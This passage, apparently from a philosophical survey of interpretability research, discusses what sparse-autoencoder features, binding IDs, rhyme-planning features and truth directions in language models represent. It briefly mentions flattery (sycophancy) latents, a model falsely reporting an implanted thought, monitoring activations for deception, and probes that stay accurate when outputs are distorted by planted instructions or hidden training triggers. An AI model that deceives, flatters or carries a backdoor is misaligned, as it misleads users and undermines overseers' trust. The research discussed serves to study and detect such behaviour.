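Gröger and colleagues found that this correction removed most of the convergence in measures of overall structure. Which inputs were nearest neighbours still matched to a significant extent across different kinds of network, but the distances between those neighbours did not. They call this more modest conclusion the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*. Matching neighbours are still a structural correspondence, but many differently shaped worlds would fit it.

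Landau and Keren argue that even perfect agreement between networks wouldn't determine what they represent, because it leaves the disjunction problem unsolved. If two image networks both respond to cows at night as they do to horses, they may both be misrepresenting the cows as horses, or they may both be correctly representing "horse or cow at night". Landau and Keren think researchers also need to identify which parts of each network carry the content, how later processing uses those parts, and how they contribute to success or failure at a task.

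Agreement between a language model and an image model is evidence against the idea that their shared structure comes only from wording, because the image model may never have processed any words. But people choose which pictures to take, and they write captions about what they notice in them. The two networks could therefore agree because both learned from what people find worth recording, which is only part of the world.

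## Features for concepts, fictions and situations described in text

Many of the features that researchers have named stand for a thing without representing anything about it, so they aren't right or wrong by themselves. A feature may stand for the Golden Gate Bridge without representing that the bridge is red, that it is open, or that there is any bridge nearby. Such a feature is like the dot for Lyon on a map of France, which is wrong only if it is in the wrong place.

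### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers bases a research programme on the difference between concepts and propositions. A *concept*, such as *cat* or *Golden Gate Bridge*, often corresponds to a thing or a category. A *proposition*, such as *the Golden Gate Bridge is large*, is true or false, and on one standard view it is made up of concepts. A *propositional attitude* is a stance towards a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true, supposing it for the sake of argument, or giving it a probability of 0.25.

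Chalmers points out that if the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active in a system, it could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". If the system represents that an earthquake has happened, we also need to know whether this is part of its model of the world or one of its goals. A system can have attitudes, in his broad sense of the word, without having a mind. For example, a thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal.

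A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, like the coffee latent, would presumably be active on denials and suppositions about the bridge as well as assertions, so its activity can be wrong only about the topic of the text. The "horse" feature in the picture-cleaning network seemed capable of a more serious error, because a photograph can't express denial or supposition. In that network, an active "horse" feature comes close to meaning "there is a horse here".

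Some latents may not stand for concepts at all. A latent for sycophancy is active when the model flatters its user, which a model could do without having any concept of flattery. Other latents may stand for whole propositions, such as one Chalmers mentions for a piece of code being unsafe. But a network can't have a latent for every proposition. The largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million latents, and even that many would cover "x admires y" for every pair among only about 5,800 people. To handle more than a small share of possible propositions, a network has to build them from reusable parts.

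### Who bit whom

"The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain the same concepts. If a network's activations were simply the sum of one direction per concept, both sentences would give

h = dog + bit + man

and a list of active features would be the same for both. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, make this point with numbers. A sum of directions for 2, 1 and 7 can't distinguish the sequence 2, 1, 7 from 2, 7, 1, yet small networks learned to reverse such sequences perfectly.

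A network could have a separate feature for each combination, such as "dog as biter" and "dog as bitten". This requires many more features, and it leaves unexplained what the two dog features have in common. Zhang and McCoy favour an older idea, the *tensor product representation*, in which each concept has a vector f, each role has a vector r, and the network stores

h = f(dog) ⊗ r(biter) + f(man) ⊗ r(bitten)

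The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, which gives a grid of numbers. In an example that leaves out the verb, *dog* is (1, 2), *man* is (3, 1), the biter's role is (1, 0) and the bitten role is (0, 1). Each word is multiplied by its role, and the two grids are added. For "The dog bit the man", the resulting grid has (1, 2) as its first column and (3, 1) as its second. For "The man bit the dog", the columns are swapped. Multiplying the grid by (1, 0) gives the first column, which is the biter's vector. Without roles, both sentences would give (1, 2) + (3, 1) = (4, 3).

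Zhang and McCoy fitted this formula, followed by a linear transformation, to the activations of three language models on sentences like "the actor will see the chef". It explained over 60% of the variation in every model, and over 90% in three models built to turn text into vectors. But the subject came first in every sentence, so the fit could reflect word order as well as grammatical role.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, describe a simpler mechanism. When a model reads "Bob lives in Peru. Alice lives in Laos", its activations are roughly

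Bob: f(Bob) + b₁  Peru: f(Peru) + b₁′

Alice: f(Alice) + b₂  Laos: f(Laos) + b₂′

The vectors b₁ and b₁′ form a pair, called a *binding ID*, that marks Bob and Peru as belonging together. Subtracting the binding vectors reduced the model's accuracy at matching items to chance. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found that the vectors mainly encode order, so b₁ and b₁′ may mean something like "first person" and "first country".

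Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested whether the words that researchers can read from a model's activations preserve who did what. They studied the "workspace", a small part of the activations that translates readily into vocabulary words. Other researchers had proposed monitoring it for signs of deception, but "the model plans to deceive the user" and "the user plans to deceive the model" would produce the same list of words. To separate role from word order, Dawlah and colleagues used active, passive and other constructions, so that the person who acts came first in some sentences and second in others.

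In all three language models, linear probes could identify the roles almost perfectly from the full activations. The probes did worse with the workspace alone than with a random part of the activations of the same size. Removing the most active workspace directions specifically damaged the model's ability to tell who did what in only one of the three. For these models, at least, someone who read only the active words would miss the distinction between roles, which the rest of the activations preserve.

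### Whether tagged concepts make a proposition

A network might keep track of who lives where without representing any proposition. Tsvetkov, in *Can We Interpret Artificial Neural Networks As Having Beliefs and Desires?*, argues that a successful probe can't rule this out, because the probe may combine information that the network stores separately. Interventions don't rule it out either, since changing one of two associated features could alter the output even if the network never combines them.

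Tsvetkov applies this argument to binding IDs. Adding matching tags to the vectors for Bob and Peru leaves two vectors, just as putting the same label on two files doesn't merge them. She calls this kind of tagging *associative binding*. *Structural binding* would combine the vectors for Bob, *lives in* and Peru into a single representation, for example by joining them end to end.

This requirement seems too strong. The words of a printed sentence also remain separate, and they express a proposition because readers respond to their arrangement. Similarly, if later layers use the tags to answer that Bob lives in Peru, tagging Bob with Laos would be a mistake about Bob. But Tsvetkov is right that the tags contain no term for the relation. They link Bob with Peru without distinguishing "lives in" from "was deported from", so the network would have to represent that difference elsewhere.

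An experiment by Meng and colleagues, which Chalmers discusses, shows that a network can represent a relation only partially. They found a middle layer that was important for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and changed its weights so that the model answered "Rome". The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", because the edit affected only what followed from mentioning the tower, not from mentioning Rome.

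Attitudes are harder to identify than propositions. One could describe the direction that steers a model towards refusing requests as a desire not to help. Tsvetkov objects that one state may contribute to several attitudes because directions overlap, and that later studies found many independent directions involved in refusal. Probes for whether a statement is true are at best evidence of something like belief, and they don't obviously extend to goals.

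Chalmers's long-term aim is a *thought log*, a running record of a system's attitudes with entries such as "Goal: I win this game of chess". But a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, which would make the record endless. Chalmers suggests recording only the active attitudes, but Tsvetkov doubts that this filtering solves the problem easily. A log of latents would at least be finite, but it would run into the problem of the dog and the man.

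### Situations described in text

When a player in a text adventure picks up the only thing in a chest, the chest becomes empty, even if the text doesn't mention it. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, use this example to introduce their search for facts that follow from a text. They define a *situation* as a complete specification of every object's properties and relations, and an *information state* as the set of all situations compatible with the text so far.

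Suppose there are only two propositions, that the key is in the chest and that someone has eaten the apple. Before the text begins, there are four possible situations. After "The only thing in the chest is an old key", only the two with the key in the chest remain, so the first proposition is true. Someone has eaten the apple in just one of these, so the second proposition is still unknown.

Li, Nye and Andreas tested two older language models, BART and T5, after further training on two kinds of text: instructions for draining, pouring and mixing liquids in beakers, and transcripts from text adventures. They used a linear probe to try to recover the final state of the objects. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the probe got every proposition right, either about one object (or pair of objects) or about the whole state.

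| Method | Beakers, one object | Beakers, whole state | Adventures, one object | Adventures, whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| Probe on a network with random weights | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Assume that nothing has changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Guess the most frequent final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

T5 clearly carried information about changes, but that information was far from complete. For a single beaker, the probe did only 13 percentage points better than assuming nothing had changed.

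The researchers then tested whether the models use this information. They wrote pairs of texts that began with the same beakers. In one text the first beaker was emptied, and in the other the second was. In the first text's activations, they replaced those for the second beaker's description with the matching activations from the other text. The result should represent both beakers as empty, which neither text described. With these activations, 75% of the instructions T5 generated next made sense for two empty beakers, compared with 38% and 29% with the original activations from the two texts.

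In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) used binding to recover propositions from their parts. One probe detects names, others detect attributes such as occupations or countries, and another compares binding IDs to match names with attributes. For "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", the method should recover WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). They trained the probes on simple template sentences, but the probes also worked when the same kind of information appeared in short stories or in Spanish.

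Feng and colleagues also examined cases where a model's answers contradicted the text because of instructions planted in it, a hidden trigger from training, or gender bias. The decoded propositions still matched the text. The dim picture of a cow left open whether a mistake lies in a feature or in the layers that use it. Here the text is the standard of correctness, so the result suggests that the mistakes lay in the layers that use the features. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) similarly recovered bindings from a text that identified a CEO as female, against the stereotype. The method of Feng and colleagues has so far worked only with a fixed list of relations and attributes.

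Other results are less favourable. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) tested models through their predictions and concluded that they either did not capture the described state or did not use it. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used probes on texts about objects in seven boxes and found no consistent record of the whole state in the activations of Llama 3.1 70B at the last token. It also warns that accuracy can be misleading if probes always answer "not present". Each object is in only one box, so such a probe would be right about the other six.

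These findings needn't conflict with those of Li, Nye and Andreas, who found most of the information about a beaker in the activations for that beaker's own description. BART and T5 process the whole text before writing, so the activations for a beaker's opening description can encode its final contents. Llama's activations depend only on earlier text. Llama may leave information about each object at different positions and combine it only when a question requires it. In that case, no single vector would correspond to the whole situation described.

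### A lantern in the chapel

Consider a short story:

> Ines locked the lantern in the boathouse. That night her brother broke the lock and carried the lantern up to the chapel. In the morning Ines went to fetch it.

Suppose a network binds *lantern* to a place. The correct place is the boathouse after the opening sentence and the chapel after the next. If the network still binds *lantern* to *boathouse* at the end, it misrepresents the story and may go on to describe Ines taking the lantern down from its hook. A feature for where Ines *thinks* the lantern is should still point to the boathouse, because nobody has told her about the theft.

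Ines, the brother and the lantern are fictional. The binding to *chapel* matches the story, but no lantern in the world corresponds to it. The story also leaves some questions unanswered. A real boathouse has a colour, but even a careful reader can't find out the colour of this one.

The binding still differs from a feature for "mentions a lantern", which is correct wherever the word appears, no matter where the lantern is. A binding that places the lantern in the boathouse becomes wrong once the lantern is moved elsewhere, even though the story never states that the boathouse no longer contains it. A feature can therefore track more than wording even when its correctness depends only on the situation the text describes.

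The same sentences could appear in a newspaper as a report of a theft in which the brother actually dropped the lantern in a lake. The binding is correct for both the story and the report if it represents where the text places the lantern. If it represents where the lantern actually is, it is wrong about the report, and also about the story unless something else in the network marks the story as fiction.

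Such a mark might indicate the network's attitude to a proposition, in Chalmers's sense. The network could represent the same proposition in both cases, but treat it as a supposition in one and as fact in the other. To find the difference, a researcher would need to ask questions whose answers depend on it, such as whether the police could interview Ines.

### Santa Claus and the planet Vulcan

Santa Claus appears in many stories but doesn't exist, so on Dretske's definition no state can carry information about him. Accounts that require only a raised probability have the same problem, because Santa is never present and nobody can measure how often a feature is active when he is. Training also couldn't have selected a feature for detecting him. Yet language models write about Santa competently, and a feature for him would presumably be easy to label.

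One candidate for the content of a Santa Claus feature is a property that nothing has, such as being a man who lives at the North Pole and delivers presents by sleigh. Chalmers argues that mental states have *narrow content*, which depends only on a system's internal states, and that researchers can often express it with a description, such as "the clear liquid around here" for "water". A description of Santa can be meaningful even if nobody fits it, and it distinguishes him from a unicorn, although neither exists. But on this view, "Santa comes down the chimney" and "Santa rides a broomstick" are equally untrue as claims about the world, so the view doesn't explain why a model should favour the first.

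If the feature instead represents a role in a body of stories, associating Santa with a chimney is correct and associating him with a broomstick is a mistake. This interpretation extends the idea of a described situation from one text to many. The difficulty is that stories contradict one another, and a later story may give Santa a broomstick.

The feature could also represent that someone is talking about Santa. That content covaries with something real, and training on text could plainly select for it. But the feature would then be correct on every mention of Santa, including "Santa Claus does not exist", so it could be wrong only about whether Santa is the topic, not about Santa himself.

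The supposed planet Vulcan helps to distinguish these candidates. In 1859, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed a planet inside Mercury's orbit to explain irregularities in Mercury's motion. Some astronomers reported seeing it, but no such planet exists. Suppose a model trained on astronomy texts from that period bound *Vulcan* to *inside Mercury's orbit*. If the content were a role in those texts or what astronomers said, the binding would be correct. But the astronomers were making a claim about the solar system, and they were wrong. The model can share their mistake only if the content is the property that nothing has.

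How the rest of the network uses the features for Vulcan and Santa could justify treating them differently. A model that includes Vulcan when it counts planets uses that feature much as it uses its Mercury feature, while a model that leaves Santa out of a list of Arctic residents treats him as fictional. This fits Chalmers's observation that information is a good guide to the content of perception and that use is a better guide for abstract concepts. But he adds that theories based on use often don't settle which of several possible contents a representation has.

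### Referential profiles

In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), the physicist Joo Yull Rhee questions whether we should look for a single link between a feature and an object. Rhee proposes that an expression refers through a *referential profile*, a structured set of descriptions, inferences, contrasts, corrections and uses. The profile for Paris describes it as the capital of France and the home of the Louvre, and distinguishes it from Paris, Texas. People build these profiles partly from perception and memory, but a language model can only inherit them from text, as numerical relations spread over many weights.

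Rhee traces part of this process to the training objective. For each token v, training adjusts the score z in proportion to

∂L/∂z = p − 1 for the token that actually comes next, and p for every other token

where L is the loss and p is the probability that the model gave the token. Suppose that after "Paris is the capital of" the model gives "France" a probability of 0.6 and "Texas" 0.1. The derivatives are −0.4 and 0.1, so training raises the score for "France" and lowers the one for "Texas". Over many different contexts, such adjustments can teach the model which facts go with which Paris.

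Profiles explain some findings well. For example, the eleven "San Francisco" latents that were a problem for Usher's account could all contribute to one profile. A profile's subject also doesn't have to exist. Santa's profile might be as detailed as Napoleon's, so the amount of detail in a profile can't show whether its subject exists.

Rhee explains many false answers as the activation of an inappropriate profile. For example, a model that places the Louvre in Paris, Texas, has presumably mixed up two profiles. This describes how some errors happen, but it assumes a standard for which profile is appropriate. If a model confuses the two cities in most of its answers, its descriptions and inferences hardly distinguish them. We could then say it has a single profile for "Paris, France, or Paris, Texas" and uses it correctly, which is the disjunction problem again. Rhee can reply that people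 distinguish the cities and correct anyone who confuses them, but then the standard comes from people, as it does for the fuel gauge.

A model can activate the appropriate profile and still be wrong. If almost every text gives the same incorrect height for a mountain, that height becomes part of the mountain's profile, and a model can repeat it without confusing one profile with another. The answer is false because the mountain's actual height is different. On the externalist theories that Rhee wants to extend, the name refers to that mountain because people have long used it to do so. The profile explains how the model finds an answer that suits the context, but explaining why the answer is false also requires the older link between the name and the mountain.

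## Features for the network's own processing, outputs and plans

Some quantities in a computation represent the state of the computation itself rather than something outside it, such as the height of a mountain. Lewis Smith gave the example of a loop counter in a program. Suppose a program doubles 7 five times and prints 224, using a counter that runs from 1 to 5 to determine when to stop. The counter represents how many doublings the program has done, not the 7 or the 224, and it can be wrong. If a fault made it skip from 2 to 4, the program would double only four times and print 112, and the counter would misrepresent the number of doublings.

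Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe a comparable case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic. They used a *cross-layer transcoder*, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and has 30 million features that learn to reproduce the calculations of the network's neurons. One feature is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, as in 36 + 59. It is also active in lists of scientific references. For volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model apparently finds the year of publication by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding, although "1959" doesn't appear in the reference. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The feature therefore seems to concern a step in the arithmetic,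 and its activity would be an error if the numbers had other endings.

### Latents that are active on much of the text

Autoencoders are supposed to produce latents that are rarely active, but they also produce *dense* latents, which are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. Researchers disagreed about whether these were by-products of training the autoencoder. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* tested this on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B by removing from the activations all the directions that the dense latents span, then training a new autoencoder on what was left. The new autoencoder learned almost no dense latents. When the researchers instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared again. The dense latents therefore come from something in the network's activations, though this test doesn't show that the network uses it.

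Most of the densest latents form pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so the autoencoder needs one latent for positive values along a line and another for negative ones. The researchers scored each pair by multiplying the cosine between the two latents' encoder rows by the cosine between their decoder columns. (A cosine is 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones.) If the two cosines are −0.95 and −0.97, the score is 0.92. Most latents active on over 30% of tokens scored above 0.9 with another latent.

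The researchers sorted the dense latents they could explain into six classes.

| Class | How the researchers identified it | What it tracks or does |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation stronger than 0.4 with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text | How far the token is into the sentence, paragraph or text |
| Context-binding | Activity over long stretches of text, then interventions | An idea in the current text, which differs from text to text |
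| Nullspace | A large share of the encoder row lies in directions that barely affect token scores | In some cases, how confident the prediction is |
| Alphabet | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes, or most suppresses, begin with the same character | The first letter of the next token |
| Meaningful-word | Part of speech predicts its activity (about 0.8, where chance is 0.5 and the maximum is 1) | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb |
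| Principal component | Its direction is close to the one along which activations vary most | Unknown |

The position latents resemble the loop counter, except that they count something in the input. Those that track paragraphs were unaffected by line breaks that the researchers added only as formatting, which suggests these latents measure distance from the start of a real paragraph. The alphabet latents concern a token that isn't in the input yet, and they are dense only in the last layer.

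The nullspace latents are named after directions that the final matrix, W_U, maps almost to zero. A component along such a direction favours no token, but it can still affect the prediction because the model rescales its last vector to a standard size before multiplying it by W_U. In a simplified case, the vector has two entries, W_U maps the second to zero, and the model divides the vector by its length. The gap between the scores of the two possible tokens is four times the first entry. For (3, 0), the first entry becomes 1, and the leading token gets a probability of 98%. For (3, 4), it becomes 0.6 and the probability is only 92%, so the second entry makes the model less confident without favouring either token.

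In Gemma 2 2B, the combined activity of one such pair correlated strongly with the *entropy* of the prediction, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. Removing the pair's direction lowered the entropy, but by much less when the researchers held the rescaling fixed.

The pair arguably represents the model's uncertainty, but it also helps to set that uncertainty, as a dial sets a radio's volume. A dial can't misrepresent the volume, even when someone turns it too high. If the pair's content were that the next token is hard to predict, however, it could be false. The selection-based account makes that content plausible, since training would favour a direction that lowers the model's confidence on unpredictable text.

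### Features that prepare a word

Lindsey and colleagues label a feature "say X" if it makes the output X more likely. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". In their analysis, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with "say a capital" features to activate "say Austin" features.

To test this, they suppressed each group in turn. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model continued with something other than a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento". They had chosen the labels before these measurements. But they report that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts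 they tried, and that their published examples are successes.

The "Texas" and "say Austin" features differ in what philosophers call *direction of fit*, as a belief differs from an intention. In Elizabeth Anscombe's example, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on both lists but the man has put margarine in his basket, the detective's list is false, while the mistake on the man's side is in what he bought. "Say Austin" is an instruction, like the shopping list. If Austin were not the capital of Texas, the mistake would lie in the features that led to the instruction.

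Language models complicate this distinction because the same activation can work as a forecast during training and as an instruction during generation. In training, the model predicts text that other people wrote, so a "say Austin" feature is a prediction, which is wrong if the writer's next word was "Houston". When the model generates text, the token it chooses becomes the next word, so the feature can cause the outcome it predicts.

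Ruth Millikan argued that some signals, which she called *pushmi-pullyu representations*, describe a situation and direct a response at the same time. The monkeys' leopard call reports a leopard and directs listeners to leave the ground, so it can be false, and it can also fail because the listeners stay on the ground. Features for "4 + 5" in Claude 3.5 Haiku seem to have a similar double role. By default, they push the model to write "9". But in the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", they also supply the 9 for the multiplication, and the model writes "27". The rest of the network can therefore use their descriptive content, that the sum is 9, without the model writing "9".

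### A rhyme chosen in advance

A feature can also represent a word that the model won't write until several words later. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model began the second line, features for the rhyming sound activated features for "rabbit" and "habit".

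When the researchers suppressed these two groups at the line break and added a "green" feature from another poem, the next line became more likely to end in "green". The same change at any other position had no effect. The planned word also influenced the wording before the rhyme. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", that wording changed to suit "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, they added the feature for "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended with the chosen word in 70% of cases. They found planned words in only about half of the poems, either because their tool missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

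The first line of the couplet doesn't mention a rabbit, so the "rabbit" feature would be wrong if it represented what the text had described so far. As a plan, it isn't wrong, and it succeeds when the line ends in "rabbit". In the 30% of cases where the added word did not appear at the end, the plan failed, but no feature misrepresented anything. The "green" feature is also active on the word "green" in ordinary text, including misspellings, so the same feature can represent a word already in the text or one planned for later. Its direction of fit depends on how the network uses it at that position.

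A probe that finds the coming rhyme at the line break doesn't prove that the model planned it, because anyone who sees a line end in "night" could guess that the next will end in "-ight". In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui could read the future rhyme from models in three families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, and more clearly from the larger ones. When they replaced activations with those from other texts, however, they found that only Gemma-3-27B depended on this information. But *What's the plan?* reports that steering changes the rhyme in many models. Both results could be right, because steering can give a direction an effect that it doesn't normally have, as it did for the number latent that Solinsky and Pakhomov nearly misread.

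### Features about what the model knows

Some features seem to represent a fact about the model itself. Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find features for known and unknown entities, and showed that these features influence whether a model judges that it can answer a question. Lindsey and colleagues found similar features in Claude 3.5 Haiku and worked out part of the mechanism. "Can't answer" features are active by default when a user asks something, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it had no definite record of him. For Michael Jordan, "known answer" features suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model replied "Basketball".

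When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. Weakening them in the question about Jordan sometimes produced answers such as "Hypothetical". But strengthening the features for unfamiliar names didn't make the model refuse to answer the question about Jordan. Many interventions also had to be very strong to have an effect, so these features are probably only part of the mechanism.

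The mechanism can also fail without any intervention. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named one that he did not write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. If these features represent that the model knows the answer, they clearly misrepresented the model's own state in this case.

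But these features might represent only that the name is familiar. In that case they were correct, and the mistake was in the layers that treated a familiar name as a sign of a known answer. The same question arose about the "horse" feature and the layers that draw a mane, but a test is easier to design here. A feature for known answers should be active when someone asks about Karpathy's profession but not when they ask about his shoe size, while a feature for familiar names should be active both times.

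A model's statements about itself need not come from features of this kind. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the school method of carrying the 1. But one set of its features had estimated the sum roughly while another worked out the last digit.

### Concepts in neither the prompt nor the output

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces the "workspace" that Dawlah and colleagues tested for information about who did what. To find it, the researchers measured how a small change in a layer's activations affects the model's last vector at the current position and all later ones. Averaging these effects over 1,000 texts gives a matrix J for each layer, and the reading is

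scores = norm(J h) W_U

where h is the vector of activations. A high score for "spider" means that activations like these tend to make the model write "spider" at some point, though it may never do so in the text at hand.

The readings often include words that appear in neither the prompt nor the output. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, they included "halfway" and "done". These are probably the closest thing to a loop counter in the experiment, since whether they are correct depends on the model's own progress. But the readings alone don't show that the model uses them.

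The researchers did test this in another case. They gave the model the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" and found "spider" among the readings in the middle layers. When they swapped the "spider" component with the "ant" component, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps worked for 70% of 50 prompts that required an unstated intermediate step. Swapping the intermediate concepts had its effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers did. This suggests that the model identifies the spider first and then finds the number, and that the swap didn't work just because the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer "8".

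The researchers also adapted an introspection test that Jack Lindsey published in 2025. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and asked what it detected. When they began its answer for it with a claim to have detected a thought, the unaltered model named an elephant. No thought had been implanted, so this was false, but it did match an active concept, since "elephant" was already among the top readings while the model processed the question.

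When the direction for "lightning" was added during the question, the model named lightning in its answer. It had not written the word earlier in the answer, so the direction didn't simply make it write "lightning" immediately. Across 100 concepts, the model named the added one in most trials.

If the added direction represents the text as being about lightning, the experimenters have made the model misrepresent the text. The direction isn't about the model, but the answer "I detect a thought about lightning" is, and the same intervention makes that answer true. A network can therefore report its own state correctly by using a feature that misrepresents its input.

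A network can also represent the same information in more than one place. The researchers gave the model Spanish passages and replaced the "Spanish" component with the "French" one. The model then said the passages were in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passages, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The swap made one part of the network misrepresent the language, but the correct information was evidently still present elsewhere.

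### Contents that no word expresses

These readings can only show content that matches a token in the model's vocabulary. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the workspace accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations, and most latents lie largely outside it. For example, when the model continued a passage whose lines were roughly equal in length, it broke its own lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared among the readings. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and swapping them changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same swap had no effect on where the model broke its lines. The model evidently tracks line length in a form that doesn't readily turn into a number word, even though the content is easy to express in English as the number of characters in the line.

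The context-binding latents are harder to describe because what they seem to represent changes from text to text. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the two latents of one pair seemed to represent "casino facts" and "looking for a buyer" in one text, but "healthcare" and "press conference" in another. Steering towards one latent often shifted the model's continuation towards the idea it had accompanied in that text. For this pair, a judging model found the match between continuations and examples unclear in 4% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 71% when they came from other texts.

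*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* suggests that such latents may mark whichever idea is currently active, although they might also represent some general property that is hard to interpret. If they mark the current idea, they work somewhat like the word "this", which follows a constant rule but refers to different things on different occasions. A fixed label such as "healthcare" would then be wrong, but people could still understand what the latents represent.

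Other latents might have contents that match no human concept, a possibility that Coelho Mollo and Millière leave open. The evidence so far can't establish this. More than half of the dense latents remain unexplained, but some of them may be noisy mixtures of ordinary features, and others may span the same space as the network's real features without lining up with any of them. A latent that nobody can label might therefore have a content with no human equivalent, an ordinary content that researchers have missed, or no content at all.

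### Whether every feature is about the input

The input determines whether each of these features is active, so each carries information about the input, but that is not enough to make them all about the input. The "Stark" latent in a network with random parameters also carries information about its input. If carrying information were enough, every feature whose activity varies would be about the input, and saying so would not help us tell their contents apart.

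On the selection-based account, what a feature represents also depends on why training favoured it. In the couplet about the carrot, the features for the rhyming sound and those for "rabbit" both carry information about how the first line ended. Training plausibly favoured the sound features because they registered that ending. It plausibly favoured the "rabbit" features, when they are active at a line break, because they helped produce a suitable next line. Similarly, a thermostat's switch carries information about the temperature, but its function is to turn on the heating.

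We can also test the objection by adding the "rabbit" feature from the line break to a poem whose first line ends in "light". If the feature represents the sound of the first line, the model should then treat that line as if it ended differently. If the feature is only a plan, the second line may now end in "rabbit", but the model should still be able to say correctly what the first line rhymes with.

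## Experiments that separate facts from wording and common belief

Adding the "rabbit" feature to a poem whose first line ends in "light" would test two accounts of what the feature represents, because they predict different results in that case. Researchers can use the same method to find out whether a feature tracks a fact, the words people use to state it, or what people commonly say. They can keep the wording nearly fixed and change the fact, or keep the fact fixed and change the wording, language, script or medium.

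### What each kind of feature should do

Suppose a feature is active on "London is in England". The feature might track whether a statement is true, whether its words often occur together, or whether most people would agree with it. These explanations predict different behaviour on other inputs.

| Input | If the feature tracks facts | If it tracks wording | If it tracks common belief |
|---|---|---|---|
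| "Londres est en Angleterre" | Active | Depends on how often the French words occur together | Active |
| "London is not in England" | Inactive | Active, because "London" and "England" are still there | Inactive |
| "Bats are blind" (false but widely believed) | Inactive | Active if the words often occur together | Active |
| "The cup is on the shelf", before and after someone secretly moves the cup | Active, then inactive | The same both times | The same both times |

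Translation and negation can show that a feature tracks more than wording, but they can't separate facts from common belief, as the sentences about bats and the cup can. A network that receives only the sentence about the cup must fail that test, because its input and activations are the same whether or not the sentence is true. For such a network, researchers can change whether a sentence is true only by changing a word or two, for example by replacing "Chicago" with "Toronto" in "The city of Chicago is in Canada".

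### Early work on truth directions

A *truth direction* is a direction in a network's activations that separates true statements from false ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for one in Llama 2 models, using simple statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. One of their probes subtracts one average from another:

θ = μ₁ − μ₀

Here μ₁ is the average activation vector for true statements and μ₀ is the average for false ones. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" correctly classified more than 95% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words as true or false. The two sets of statements share very little vocabulary, so the probes can't have relied on particular words.

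Probes trained to identify true statements might still have relied on how probable a sentence was. For affirmative statements about cities, truth correlated with the log probability that the largest model assigned to the text (r = 0.85). For negated statements the correlation was −0.63, because the model assigns a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in", which makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark therefore trained a control probe on text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely token. This probe did worse than chance at identifying true statements in some datasets, especially those where true sentences tended to be improbable.

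Marks and Tegmark also added θ to the activations for false statements about Spanish words and asked the model to label the statements. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labelled them "TRUE" as confidently as it labelled true statements, one truth direction scored 0.85 in the 13-billion-parameter model. The control direction scored 0.70, although it classified statements poorly, and they could not explain why. Truth and probability correlated at 0.95 for these statements, so the intervention supports the claim that the model uses a representation of truth less strongly than the classification results do.

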